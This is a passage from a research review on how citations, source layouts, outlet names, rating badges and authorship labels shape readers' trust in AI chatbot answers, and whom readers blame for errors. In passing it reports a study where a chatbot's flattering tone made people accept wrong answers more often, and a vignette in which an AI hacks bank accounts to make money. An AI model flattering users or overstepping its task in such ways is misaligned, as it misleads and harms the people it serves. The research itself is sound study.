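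The task seems to have mattered at least as much as the layout. In 2025, when nobody had to cite anything, people opened an average of 0.85 sources with the collapsible list and 0.32 with hover cards. In 2026, both figures were about four or five times higher. The video and an easier way of inserting citations may have contributed, but the obvious difference is that people needed sources to finish the task. People opened roughly 7 to 18 sources per hundred answers in 2025 and 25 to 93 in 2026, compared with about one in Pew's data.

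### What the layouts did to knowledge, agreement and judgement

In He and Liu's results for 2025, the effect of showing sources on how much people felt they had learned depended on the number of citations in the chat. Their regressions estimate each layout's effect in a chat with no citations and how much that effect changes with each citation the AI adds. Compared with showing no sources, the sidebar's estimated effect was −1.93 with no citations and rose by 0.08 per citation, while the footer's was −1.28 and rose by 0.05. Both effects therefore reach zero at about 25 citations. Chats in the 2026 experiment contained about 26, so if those in 2025 were similar, the average participant felt they had learned about as much with visible sources as without any.

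The starting penalties were larger for interest in the topic (−2.45 for the collapsible list, −2.84 for hover cards and −2.69 for the sidebar), and would disappear only after about 40 citations. Most people with these layouts therefore probably ended up somewhat less interested than people who saw no sources. He and Liu don't test why.

Only the sidebar significantly changed agreement (coefficient +1.89), and He and Liu suggest that a display that stays beside the text may be more persuasive. There are several reasons to doubt this. The estimate applies to a chat without citations, in which the sidebar would be empty. Each citation lowered it by 0.06, which would leave about 0.3 at 26 citations, though this slope was not statistically significant and could be zero. "Agreement" also seems to mean agreement with the policy rather than with the AI's answer, and it isn't clear why a sidebar should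 make people favour both gene editing and stricter regulation. The result was also one of many tests and only just reached statistical significance.

In the 2025 experiment, people did not rate the AI as significantly more credible with any of the four source layouts than without sources. This doesn't contradict Li and Aral, because the gain they found, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, would be too small to detect with about 80 people per group. In the 2026 experiment, the layouts also made no significant difference to trust, confidence or how transparent the system seemed. He and Liu call this a "design safety zone", in which companies can make sources more prominent without losing users' trust, but with about 90 people per layout, they can rule out only large losses.

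To measure how well people evaluated the evidence, the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.1, grade the 2026 essays for skills such as combining several sources and judging the strength of evidence. As the AI supplied more citations, essays written with the sidebar scored higher for combining sources, and essays written with hover cards scored higher for judging evidence. The sidebar's advantage over the collapsible list began at about 22 citations and the hover cards' at about 18, so a typical participant would have gained only a little.

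The number of citations was not random either, because it depended on how many questions people asked and what they asked about. People who chat for longer may also write better essays. The evidence is stronger that the sidebar changed how people worked. After a spell of writing, people with the sidebar went back to the sources 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people with the collapsible list. People with hover cards tended to insert a citation and carry on writing.

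Neither experiment controlled whether the AI's answers were right, so neither can show whether a layout helps people reject a wrong one.

### When people can search for themselves

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could check an answer by following the working links in it, clicking a button below it that opened Google's results for the question, or using any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

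Of the participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website (one that wasn't a chatbot or an AI summary) on all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did so on only some questions. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they checked. The strongest predictor was how much they trusted chatbots in general. People with high trust were much less likely to visit other sites and more likely to put further questions to the same chatbot. Participants were also more likely to visit a website if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something participants brought to the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in a mistake would presumably report less trust, so some of the relationship may be due to checking lowering trust.

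Participants still relied on wrong answers even though they had access to the web. Their odds of choosing the right option were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. The team's regression implies that a typical participant accepted a wrong answer about 35% of the time when the chatbot wrote in a neutral tone, and about 53% of the time when it opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

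Surprisingly, people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers think that participants anchored on the chatbot's answer and took a single page that agreed with it as confirmation. Another explanation is that the team based each wrong answer on the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a quick search would often have seemed to confirm the mistake. For example, the chatbot named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person. Many web pages support this, but French Guiana is a French territory and the right answer was Suriname. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the sources tended to be accurate, people who clicked did better. Checking seems to help when the first page someone finds is right, but hard questions with conflicting sources require more careful checking.

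In the experiment, the chatbot's own links also accounted for only 1% of the ordinary pages that participants visited, or around 20 out of some 2,000. Participants who wanted to check an answer used a search engine instead, no doubt partly because the researchers had provided a button for it. People may also use search engines to check answers in ordinary life. Shi and colleagues found that 79% of ChatGPT sessions had a visit to or from a search engine within half an hour before or after. Most of these visits were probably unrelated, but some will have been checks that click rates on citations don't measure.

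### Telling readers that the answer may be wrong

Since people don't seem to notice which answers need checking, the AI could tell them. Sohn and colleagues tested this in the six-person pilot described earlier, in which some answers came with a matching source and others with an unrelated one. Half of the answers also began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers with this warning and 30% of those without it. The difference is large, but the sample was small and researchers were in the room with the participants.

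The warning also made people adopt fewer answers, by about 7 percentage points with a matching source and 10 with an unrelated one. The researchers conclude that the warning works mainly where it is needed. But each kind of source had only 60 answers with the warning and 60 without, so adoption fell by four answers with a matching source and six with an unrelated one, and the conclusion depends on that difference of two answers.

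A more basic problem with treating fewer adoptions as an improvement is that half of the answers were correct, and an unrelated link doesn't indicate whether the answer above it is true. Participants who opened an unrelated source rejected most of those answers, probably including most of the correct ones. They couldn't search the web, and a bad link was their only clue. The warning also appeared on both correct and incorrect answers. Such a warning would help readers in practice only if the model gave it more often with incorrect answers.

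### What an unopened link does

Readers can learn something from a source without opening it, depending on the display. The boxes in He and Liu's layouts show titles, so a reader could see that a page about a mumps outbreak has nothing to do with the Gulf of Mexico. The title would not expose the false claim about poultry in Shropshire, because the BBC article was about bird flu. A numeral alone would not expose either error. On a phone, Google's summary may not display any sources until the reader taps "Show more", in which case the links can't affect what the reader thinks before then.

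A link that readers don't open therefore does little to protect them from a wrong answer, and earlier experiments found that it can make the answer look slightly more trustworthy. Hiding the details behind a click produced the most reading, so companies that want readers to check sources have some reason to do this. The evidence for telling readers that an answer is uncertain is weaker. Sources that are always visible attract the cursor and may help people who are writing something long. Nobody has yet shown that any of these displays makes readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

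## Experiments and surveys on outlet names, logos and rating badges

People who never open a source may still notice who published it. The bare numerals in Ding and colleagues' study usually hid this, but commercial assistants often show a name or a logo. Publishers believe that names and logos matter a great deal, and a survey they commissioned in 2026 appears to support them. The experimental evidence is much weaker. Nobody seems to have directly tested the effect of names and logos on AI answers, and in older experiments with news headlines, an outlet's name had little effect by itself. Explicit ratings of outlets had a larger effect in survey experiments, but almost none when people had them on their own computers.

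### The publishers' survey

The polling company Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source it cited, around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

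Reeves concludes that a trusted brand "rubs off" on the AI system that cites it, but the survey can't show this, because Ipsos recorded what people already thought of their sources and did not assign sources to them at random. If half the public trusted nearly everything, including newspapers and chatbots, and the other half trusted almost nothing, the first half would report high trust in both the outlet and the answer, and the second half would report low trust in both. Ipsos would then find a steep gradient like the one Reeves describes, even if removing the outlets' names would change nobody's trust in the answers.

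An answer can also affect how people see the outlet named as its source. They may think better of the outlet if they recognise the answer as correct, or decide that it is biased if they dislike the answer. People also tend to answer similar survey questions consistently, and few would say that they completely distrust a source but trust an answer that relies on it.

The 25% trust figure for neutral sources is the most surprising, because Ding and colleagues' participants rated even uncited answers highly. Reeves calls the figure an "average trust", but it may be the share of people who chose one of the top options on a scale. In that case, many of the other 75% could have trusted the answer moderately.

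The AOP represents companies that want AI firms to pay for their journalism, and Reeves uses the findings to argue that AI platforms can't do without publishers. This is no reason to doubt Ipsos's count of the replies, but the causal reading of the figures comes from the AOP and would help publishers in licensing negotiations.

Another of the AOP's claims fits its own numbers poorly. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (AOP, 2026) describes a "trust paradox" in which people who trust a source more are more likely to accept the AI answer without clicking. But Reeves reports that 32% of people who completely trust the sources are willing to stop at the AI answer, compared with 35% of those who completely distrust them. People who trust a source also click more, with almost half saying they will open at least one link. The distrustful people who stop may have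 given up on the answer rather than accepted it.

In the survey, 37% of respondents did not realise AI tools can fabricate information or sources. This may be its most useful finding for the study of labels, because these people have little reason to wonder whether the outlet named under an answer published the statement.

### The same text under different names

To test whether an outlet's name has an effect, researchers would need to show randomly assigned groups the same AI answer, with a different outlet credited for each group. No published experiment seems to have done this, and the closest ones vary something other than the name.

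*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. They saw an example of a chatbot conversation on a phone, in which the answer was about gardening, mathematics or a medical question and was either right or wrong. Beneath the answer, some people saw source icons, some saw a rating of the chatbot's confidence, some saw icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", and some saw nothing.

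Both icons and confidence ratings had a small effect on first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This matters little for everyday use, because nobody tells ordinary readers which answers are right. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers whatever appeared beneath them. The experiment compared answers with and without icons, so it can't show whether one outlet's icon has more effect than another's. Most of the team worked at Meta, which has its own AI assistant.

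Before the experiment, the team interviewed eight AI users, who talked as though the identity of a source mattered. They mentioned news organisations, government sites and academic papers, and some said one credible source was enough. One took the presence of a link as a sign that the system had done some research. The experiment didn't test whether these views affect how people respond to an icon on a phone.

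Other experiments change the supposed author of a text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged whether comments contained logical fallacies. Among the 415 who correctly identified the label they had seen, average trust was 3.69 when the label credited a human, 2.88 when it credited an AI and 2.71 when there was no label. The difference between the AI label and no label was not statistically significant. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which Xu and colleagues gave 543 people corrections of false health claims. Corrections that named a government health authority as the source worked better than those that named an AI chatbot or no source.

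A respected name can make people trust a text more, but in these experiments readers saw the authority or the human labeled as the text's author. A person using ChatGPT knows, or ought to know, that ChatGPT wrote the answer and that the outlet is only a source. The outlet's name would probably affect them less, unless they mistake the outlet for the author.

Many people may also miss the label. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, had 774 German adults read a short text about nutrition written by ChatGPT. For half of them, a sentence directly below the text named ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, as the author. The note did not affect how trustworthy, interesting or comprehensible people found the text, or whether they meant to follow it. Only 41.5% of those shown the note could report afterwards that an AI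 had written the text.

Readers are more likely to overlook an icon the size of a letter than a full sentence. If four in ten readers notice an outlet's name, and it raises their trust by half a standard deviation, the average gain across all readers is about a fifth of a standard deviation. A small average effect could therefore be consistent with a substantial effect among the readers who notice the label.

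### Names and logos beside headlines

Psychologists studied outlet names on social media before AI assistants existed, because platforms hoped that showing the publisher would help people spot false news. *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* reports experiments with real headlines formatted as Facebook posts. In the first, 562 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. Some saw no publisher, some saw the publisher's web domain in small grey text, and some saw both the domain and a large banner with the publisher's logo. Showing the publisher had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were or whether they would share them. A repeat of the comparison between the grey text and the banner, with 1,845 people, also found no significant effect.

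The researchers suspected that people could already tell from most headlines what sort of outlet had published them. They asked one group how much it trusted each publisher and another how accurate each headline seemed with no publisher shown. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.73 for the original 24 headlines, and 0.53 and 0.43 for a larger set of 600. Implausible headlines usually came from sites that people already distrusted, so seeing the site's name gave them no new information.

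An outlet's name should then affect belief only when the outlet's reputation conflicts with how plausible the headline seems. The researchers tested this with 2,007 people and 30 headlines. Naming a distrusted site lowered belief in headlines that seemed plausible, and naming a mainstream outlet raised belief in headlines that seemed implausible. Otherwise, naming the source made little difference.

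The lower belief in plausible headlines from distrusted sites was probably not an improvement. The researchers fact-checked 120 such headlines and found that 65 were entirely true, 34 contained some falsehood and 21 could not be settled. Naming the site would therefore have reduced belief in more true headlines than false ones.

Language models write fluent, measured prose, so most statements in AI answers probably seem plausible. If the headline results carry over, a trusted outlet's name would make most answers only slightly more believable, while a distrusted outlet's name would make them less believable. A trusted name would have the most effect on surprising statements, making them more believable whether they were real news or mistakes.

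Other research suggests that outlets can have a large effect when readers learn more than a name. In one experiment in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, participants rated factual headlines 1.29 standard deviations more reliable when told the outlet was highly credible than when told it had low credibility. That difference is more than ten times the gain that Li and Aral found from adding links to AI answers. In another experiment in the paper, outlets that shared the participant's politics had an advantage of only 0.33 standard deviations.

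This makes sense, because a description shapes what readers think of an outlet, while a name only reminds them of what they already think, if they have heard of it. The large figure also comes from comparing two extremes, so it is not an estimate of what citing the BBC instead of an unknown site adds to an answer.

### The missing experiment

The headline results suggest how to test outlet names on AI answers. Researchers could write a set of answers, half of them wrong, with some surprising statements in each half. They could then randomly credit the same text to a widely trusted outlet, a widely distrusted one, an invented one or just a number, or show it without a label. Participants should rate their trust in the outlets, among many others, about a week beforehand so that the answers can't affect those ratings.

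Participants would need to answer the questions themselves as well as rate their trust, because the two measures gave opposite results in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The researchers should also ask at the end which outlet the answer cited, since König's participants often missed a full sentence.

The number of people a study needs depends on the size of the effect. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,600 people per group if each person rates one answer, and fewer if each rates several. But if an outlet's reputation raised the share of people who trust an answer from 25% to 90%, as a causal reading of the AOP's figures implies, twenty people per group would be plenty. A small pilot could therefore rule out that reading, even if measuring the true effect took a much larger study.

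### Rating badges on the open web

Ratings are meant to give readers information that an outlet's name does not. The best known come from NewsGuard, an American company whose journalists score websites from 0 to 100. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022) lists the nine criteria. A site earns up to 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 for correcting errors, 12.5 for handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly, and 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines. The remaining 25 points are for openness about owners, advertising, managers and writers. NewsGuard considers a site that scores 60 or more to generally meet basic standards.

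Under these weights, a site that failed only the test for repeatedly publishing false content would still score 78. Such a site would probably fail other tests too, so the case may be rare. But it shows that the score summarizes an outlet's conduct and only partly measures whether its articles are true.

Ratings of news sources have done fairly well in survey experiments. In a large experiment with Americans, Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023) added one-to-five-star ratings of the source's trustworthiness to headlines (*Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*). Participants became less willing to share false headlines and better at telling them from true ones. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* reports a similar benefit in a simulated social media feed.

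Results differ when people see ratings in their own browsing. In May and June 2020, Aslett, Guess and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which was then free (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, 2022). The extension put a green shield beside reliable sites and a red one beside unreliable sites in search results and social media feeds. Of those offered the payment, 95% installed it and 80% still had it in the last week of the trial. The team surveyed 3,337 people and recorded the browsing of 968 of them.

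After about three weeks, the badges had made no detectable difference to how much news people read from unreliable sites, their trust in the media, or their belief in popular false stories about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to rule out all but tiny effects on trust or belief (less than about 0.07 standard deviations).

One reason is that few participants needed the warning. More than 65% of those whose browsing the team recorded had visited no unreliable news sites in the weeks beforehand, and only 1.5% read news with an average score below 60. Among the tenth who read the least reliable news, the average score rose by 5.4% during the trial and 8.6% in the two weeks after it. The team did not plan this analysis in advance, and it covers only about a hundred people.

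NewsGuard's summary of the study emphasizes that gain and contrasts "the first two weeks of access" with the second two weeks. Aslett and colleagues report that the later period began on 1 July, when the company disabled the extension's free features. A larger effect after the badges were gone could mean that people had learned which sites to avoid, or it could be noise. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What we know about reducing misinformation* compares the survey experiments with this field trial and rates the evidence for source labels as "Tentative".

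Survey experiments and home browsing differ mainly in what people see. In a survey, researchers show everyone false headlines and badly rated sites, but at home people mostly read outlets they already know. AI assistants may be closer to the survey, because the system chooses the sources. Someone who has never visited a Russian state news agency can still receive an answer that relies on one. Badges might therefore be more useful in AI answers than they were on the open web, but this is an untested guess.

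### When ChatGPT gives the rating

Readers may also trust a badge more or less depending on who issued the rating. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) compared ratings from ChatGPT with labels from Ground News, a service that classifies news by political leaning. The study randomly assigned 1,000 people to four groups and showed each person 21 political headlines. One group saw no labels. The other three saw the real Ground News labels, the same labels with the political leaning reversed, or ChatGPT's verdict that the headline was accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. Participants rated each headline's accuracy, and how likely they were to share it, from 0 to 10.

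Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings most, with ChatGPT's verdicts close behind, although the title suggests that ChatGPT had the most influence. ChatGPT did have the largest effect on willingness to share. It also affected liberals, moderates and conservatives in much the same way, whereas people discounted a Ground News label when the headline went against their own politics, and conservatives responded to these labels least. The best support for the title is probably the sharp fall in accuracy ratings when ChatGPT rated a headline inaccurate, because it shows people following the AI's rating.

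The comparison between the two raters isn't fair, however. ChatGPT's label rated the headline's accuracy, which is what participants had to judge, while a Ground News label describes political leaning, which doesn't show whether a headline is true. It is odd that such a label raised perceived accuracy at all, and odder that the reversed labels did too. People may have taken any official-looking label as a sign that somebody had checked the story, which fits Li and Aral's "veneer of rigor" explanation.

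Hoq and colleagues didn't record which headlines were true, so higher ratings could mean better or worse judgement. Several of their tests also treat some 21,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, a flaw shared with Ding and colleagues' regression. Counts of likes, shares and comments made no detectable difference to the ratings. This is further evidence that labels don't work by showing other people's approval, at least when it comes from anonymous strangers.

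### NewsGuard's badges in ChatGPT and Gemini

In May 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced that its ratings "now appear" in answers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The company's browser extension adds the ratings, not OpenAI or Google, so only people who install it see them. It now costs $4.95 a month after a free two-week trial. The extension puts a score beside each source the assistant cites and gives access to a "Nutrition Label", a report on the site's ownership, content and practices. In NewsGuard's example, an answer about Ukrainian border crossings cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, and the extension showed a score of 15 out of 100 with a warning to "proceed with maximum caution".

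NewsGuard has labels for more than 13,000 news and information sites. AI assistants also cite government documents, encyclopedias, company websites and other sources, so some citations will probably have no score. In the 2022 study that listed the criteria, NewsGuard's database covered between 20% and 60% of the links that American politicians had posted, excluding links to social media and search engines. The database has probably grown since, and AI assistants may cite a different mix of sites.

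The announcement contains no evidence about readers. Its main statistic, that leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time when prompted on controversial news topics, describes the problem but doesn't show that badges reduce it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the badges in AI answers. Independent researchers may find one hard to run because the terms of service prohibit any research use, according to Mozilla's page for the Firefox version of the extension. User ratings on that page are split, with 128 of 247 giving the extension five stars and 93 giving it one.

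NewsGuard also profits from concern about unreliable AI sources, because it sells an AI chatbot that answers only from outlets it rates as reliable. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard had a commercial interest in the problem when it audited chatbots' election answers. Its ratings may still be sound, but the company is not a neutral judge of whether people need them.

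The older evidence on badges also may not apply to AI answers because an AI answer may change what the outlet reported. A badge beside a headline rates the outlet that published that headline. With AI answers, TASS's low score would still be a useful warning, but a high score could make readers more likely to believe a false sentence like the one about poultry in Shropshire. A fair test of the badges would have to include answers that misreport well-rated outlets as well as answers that accurately repeat badly rated ones.

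## Whom readers take to be the author, and whom they blame for errors

Publishers fear that readers who believe a false sentence under the BBC's name, and later learn that it was false, will blame the outlet as well as the AI. In a BBC survey, about a third of British adults agreed that the news source should be held responsible for such errors. This seems to support the publishers' fear, though a person can hold the source responsible and still know that a machine wrote the sentence. Experiments on authorship show that readers interpret even a plain credit line in very different ways. Nobody seems to have measured whether an outlet loses trust after an AI answer contains an error under its name.

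### The BBC's survey

The BBC surveyed 2,000 people across the UK with Ipsos and published the results in October 2025, alongside the European broadcasters' audit of AI answers. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, quotes the main findings on blame. The BBC reported that 35% of UK adults "instinctively agree" that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. It found that 36% said AI providers should ensure answers are accurate, 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules, and 23% said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when the AI's summary caused the error.

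The BBC has two figures for the share of people who hold outlets responsible, 35% and 23%. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on each is about two percentage points, so the gap is too large to be chance and probably comes from the form of the questions. The 36%, 31% and 23% add up to 90%, which suggests that people picked one answer from a list and that the other 10% picked something else or didn't know. If so, 23% is the share who chose news providers over AI companies or the government. The 35% agreed with a statement that, in its published wording, names only the news source.

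People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, and someone who agrees that the cited source is responsible for an error may also hold the AI company responsible. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that people in every age group held the cited source "at least partly" responsible, which fits shared blame better than blame for the source alone.

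In other research, too, where people place blame depends on which parties they can choose from. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors divided the fault for harms involving generative AI, first with the AI among the parties they could blame and then without it. The paper calls fault that ends up with somebody else "blame leakage". A statement that mentions only the news source could have a similar effect, since a respondent who is annoyed about AI errors has nobody else to blame.

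A bigger problem is that the phrase "AI-generated news" is ambiguous. A respondent might think of ChatGPT summarising a BBC article, or of a newspaper using AI to write its own stories. In the second case, it is correct to hold the newspaper responsible for mistakes. British audiences do think about that case. In Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a separate BBC study of 2,000 adults from April and May 2025, 63% wanted the government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media, but people still held media brands directly responsible for how they used it. An unknown share of the 35% may have been expressing this reasonable view.

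According to the EBU report, 42% of adults say they would trust the original news source less if an AI news summary contained errors. Respondents were predicting their reaction to a hypothetical case. The question also mentioned both the errors and the possibility of trusting the original source less, which ordinary readers would have to work out for themselves. The figure doesn't show how much less people would trust the outlet, or how many would trust the AI less.

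Other people stated the prediction more firmly when they repeated it. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* (2025), an announcement on the site of a broadcasters' trade association, says that when people see errors, "they blame news providers as well as AI developers". Ponsford's headline presents the loss of trust as something that AI companies already cause. But the published figures record only people's opinions about who should be responsible and what they expect they would do themselves. Security Management also gives 42% as the share of adults who completely trust AI summaries. The EBU and AIB both put that share at just over a third, so the magazine has probably attached the 42% to the wrong finding.

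### Blame without authorship

Suppose the hen keeper from the bird-flu example agreed that the BBC should be held responsible for the false sentence about Shropshire. Her answer could reflect source confusion (she thinks the BBC wrote it) or endorsement confusion (she thinks the BBC approved it). She might think the BBC's article contained the mistake and ChatGPT repeated it. Or she might know that ChatGPT made the mistake but think the BBC should police what appears under its name.

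Someone who thinks the article was wrong is mistaken about where the error came from but may know who wrote the answer, and someone who thinks the BBC should protect its name isn't mistaken. The survey's 35% figure combines all four beliefs.

The 23% figure is slightly more informative than the 35%, because the BBC describes the error as a product of AI summarisation. If respondents read those words, they had just learned that the outlet didn't make the mistake, and they still held it responsible. In that case, most of the 23% were describing the outlet's duty rather than who caused the error. But the BBC may have added those words when summarising a shorter question, in which case the figure is as ambiguous as the 35%.

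Psychologists have a good explanation for why people might blame an outlet for text they know it didn't write. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* draws on the path model of blame by Malle and colleagues. In this model, blame for an unintended harm depends on whether a person had an obligation to prevent it and was able to. Respondents can believe that an outlet meets both conditions without believing that it wrote the text. People who think the BBC can correct ChatGPT's answers will blame the BBC more than people who know it can't, whoever they think the author is.

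Studies of blame for AI errors rarely include a cited source, so they don't show how people would divide blame between an outlet and an AI company. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including blame and how far each had caused the harm. If people apply the same reasoning to a wrong answer that cites an outlet, they will blame the AI more than the outlet, since the outlet is further from the harm and did nothing wrong. But the user had given an innocent instruction, and people may be less lenient toward a newspaper they already suspect of bias.

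In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when explaining who was responsible for an error, so "the AI" may be too broad an answer option for a survey. Asking who wrote or approved the sentence would separate readers who blame a party because they mistake it for the source from those who think it had a duty to prevent the error. Trademark researchers have long asked this kind of question.

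### What chatbot users think happens to a source

*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), describes interviews with people in the United States and India who use AI chatbots at least once a week and keep up with current events. The researchers completed at least 18 or so interviews in each country and sought as much variety as possible in age, income, education, politics and other characteristics (CNTI, *About This Study*). Interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. This method can show how people reason, but not how many reason that way.

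Interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* compared chatbots with people and often assumed that a chatbot had "read" and "understood" the pages it linked to. They therefore largely assumed that its answer reflected those pages accurately, which could lead them to blame an outlet for an error the AI made. One Indian interviewee called AI chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up what humans have stored.

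Someone who thinks a chatbot faithfully passes on what outlets publish can still tell the two apart, and would pass a test of source confusion. But if an answer turned out to be wrong, that reader would assume the mistake came from the outlet, and would blame it for an article it never published. This is an inference from what CNTI's interviewees said about answers they believed, since CNTI doesn't report anybody reasoning this way after a real error. It is consistent with the publishers' survey, in which many people didn't realise that AI tools can make things up.

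Interviewees also judged an answer's credibility by the sites it cited. They typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links to see which sites were there, without reading the pages. One American said that "you can always double check if you want to", and took this as a reason not to check. This is almost exactly the explanation that Ding and colleagues drew from Baier, though one interview can't show that it holds generally.

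The same people were much more forgiving of chatbots than of news organisations. Well over half recalled getting inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once, though few could describe a particular case. They gently corrected the chatbot and asked again, and the errors they remembered hadn't put them off using it. They didn't show the same patience with articles, which they couldn't reply to, and many held a low opinion of the news media in general. CNTI suggests that people give chatbots a second chance because they can reply to them.

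*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found a similar tolerance in 49% of its participants, who said that their experience of made-up answers had not changed their trust in language models. Another 20% reported a small drop in trust and 31% a significant one. Some of the last group hadn't known that such errors happen until the researchers showed them an example. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

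If people forgive the chatbot and are already suspicious of the media, they could blame a named outlet more than it deserves. But the suspicion could also have the opposite effect, because people who already distrust newspapers have less trust to lose. And the interviewees forgave errors that they mostly attributed to the chatbot, such as last year's football schedule or articles that were months out of date. They weren't choosing whether to blame the chatbot or an outlet named beside the mistake.

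### How readers fill in a credit line

Most AI products state somewhere that an AI wrote the answer, but readers may still credit the text to an outlet. Research on newspaper bylines suggests that readers don't take statements about who wrote a text literally.

Steve Bien-Aimé, Mu Wu, Alyssa Appelman and Haiyan Jia showed 269 American adults the same Associated Press article about the safety of the sweetener aspartame. Each participant saw one of five bylines: a staff writer; a staff writer "with AI tool", "with AI assistance" or "with AI collaboration"; or "by AI" (Dolan, 2025, *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests*). Participants then explained in their own words what they thought the byline meant.

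Many readers who were told that AI had written the article still assumed that a person had guided or edited it. According to the University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved*, people who saw the byline "staff writer" thought AI had done some of the work because no person was named. Readers who knew more about the media were more likely to believe that AI had done most of the writing, but readers' attitudes to AI made no significant difference.

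In the byline study, readers who saw "by AI" assumed that a human had contributed, though the byline mentioned none. Readers of an AI answer that cites the BBC might likewise assume that a BBC journalist wrote the facts and ChatGPT shortened them. They would then treat the sentence about Shropshire as the journalist's work, apart from the wording. Nobody has tested whether readers do this, but the byline study shows that a notice saying an AI wrote the text may not be enough to prevent it. It also shows that asking people to explain a label in their own words reveals beliefs that a rating scale would miss.

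Earlier experiments on headlines seem to contradict this finding. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) reviews one in which people thought headlines labeled "AI-generated" were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The researchers attributed this to readers assuming that AI had done everything without supervision. Readers may have imagined an editor behind a full news agency article because it looks like the product of a newsroom, while a headline gives them little to go on. AI answers with several named outlets beneath them probably look more like the article.

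Readers' beliefs about the author also affect their trust inconsistently. In a second paper on the aspartame experiment, participants who credited a higher percentage of the work to AI found the article less credible. But in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants who recognised that AI had written the health conversations they read were no more or less inclined to believe them than the many who misjudged who had written them. Song, Suau and Santos Silva (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, gave 1,601 people in Spain and the UK fake news articles and found no significant difference in trust between those written by humans and those written by ChatGPT.

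The difference may come from the task. The byline experiment drew attention to authorship in a field where readers expect a human writer, and people who disliked the article may have guessed that AI wrote it. Either way, how much readers trust a text doesn't show who they think wrote it, so researchers have to ask them.

The best evidence on the effect of a label itself comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). Its 3,861 participants came from a panel recruited from randomly selected British postal addresses, so the results describe the public better than those from volunteers on a paid research site. In mid-2024, all participants read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial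 intelligence".

The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or concern about misinformation online. König and colleagues found no effect of a similar sentence on trust, but they had a fifth as many participants and could easily have missed an effect this small.

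The label did much less harm among the half of participants who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The regression results imply a drop of roughly 0.08 points for them and 0.24 for the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. Only 47% of those asked said they had heard quite a lot or a great deal about generative AI, and the public has had more than two years since then to get used to it, so the same label might have less effect now.

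This experiment could have measured damage to trust in an outlet, since it put a machine-written report on what looked like a BBC page. But the researchers didn't ask participants whether they trusted the BBC less afterwards or whom they considered responsible for the article.

Some researchers think more detailed credit would help. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a mock social media feed in which people who post images record how and why they used AI, and viewers can open the record. In the test, 15 creators prepared posts about the US-Iran conflict, and 15 viewers judged a set of nine posts.

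The creators' records were often wrong. One image, of a radar site, came with no original photograph, but nine of the 15 creators attached a source image. Three attached links to AI conversations, all of which belonged to other images. So people filling in a source box can make much the same error as a language model, citing a real source that has nothing to do with the content.

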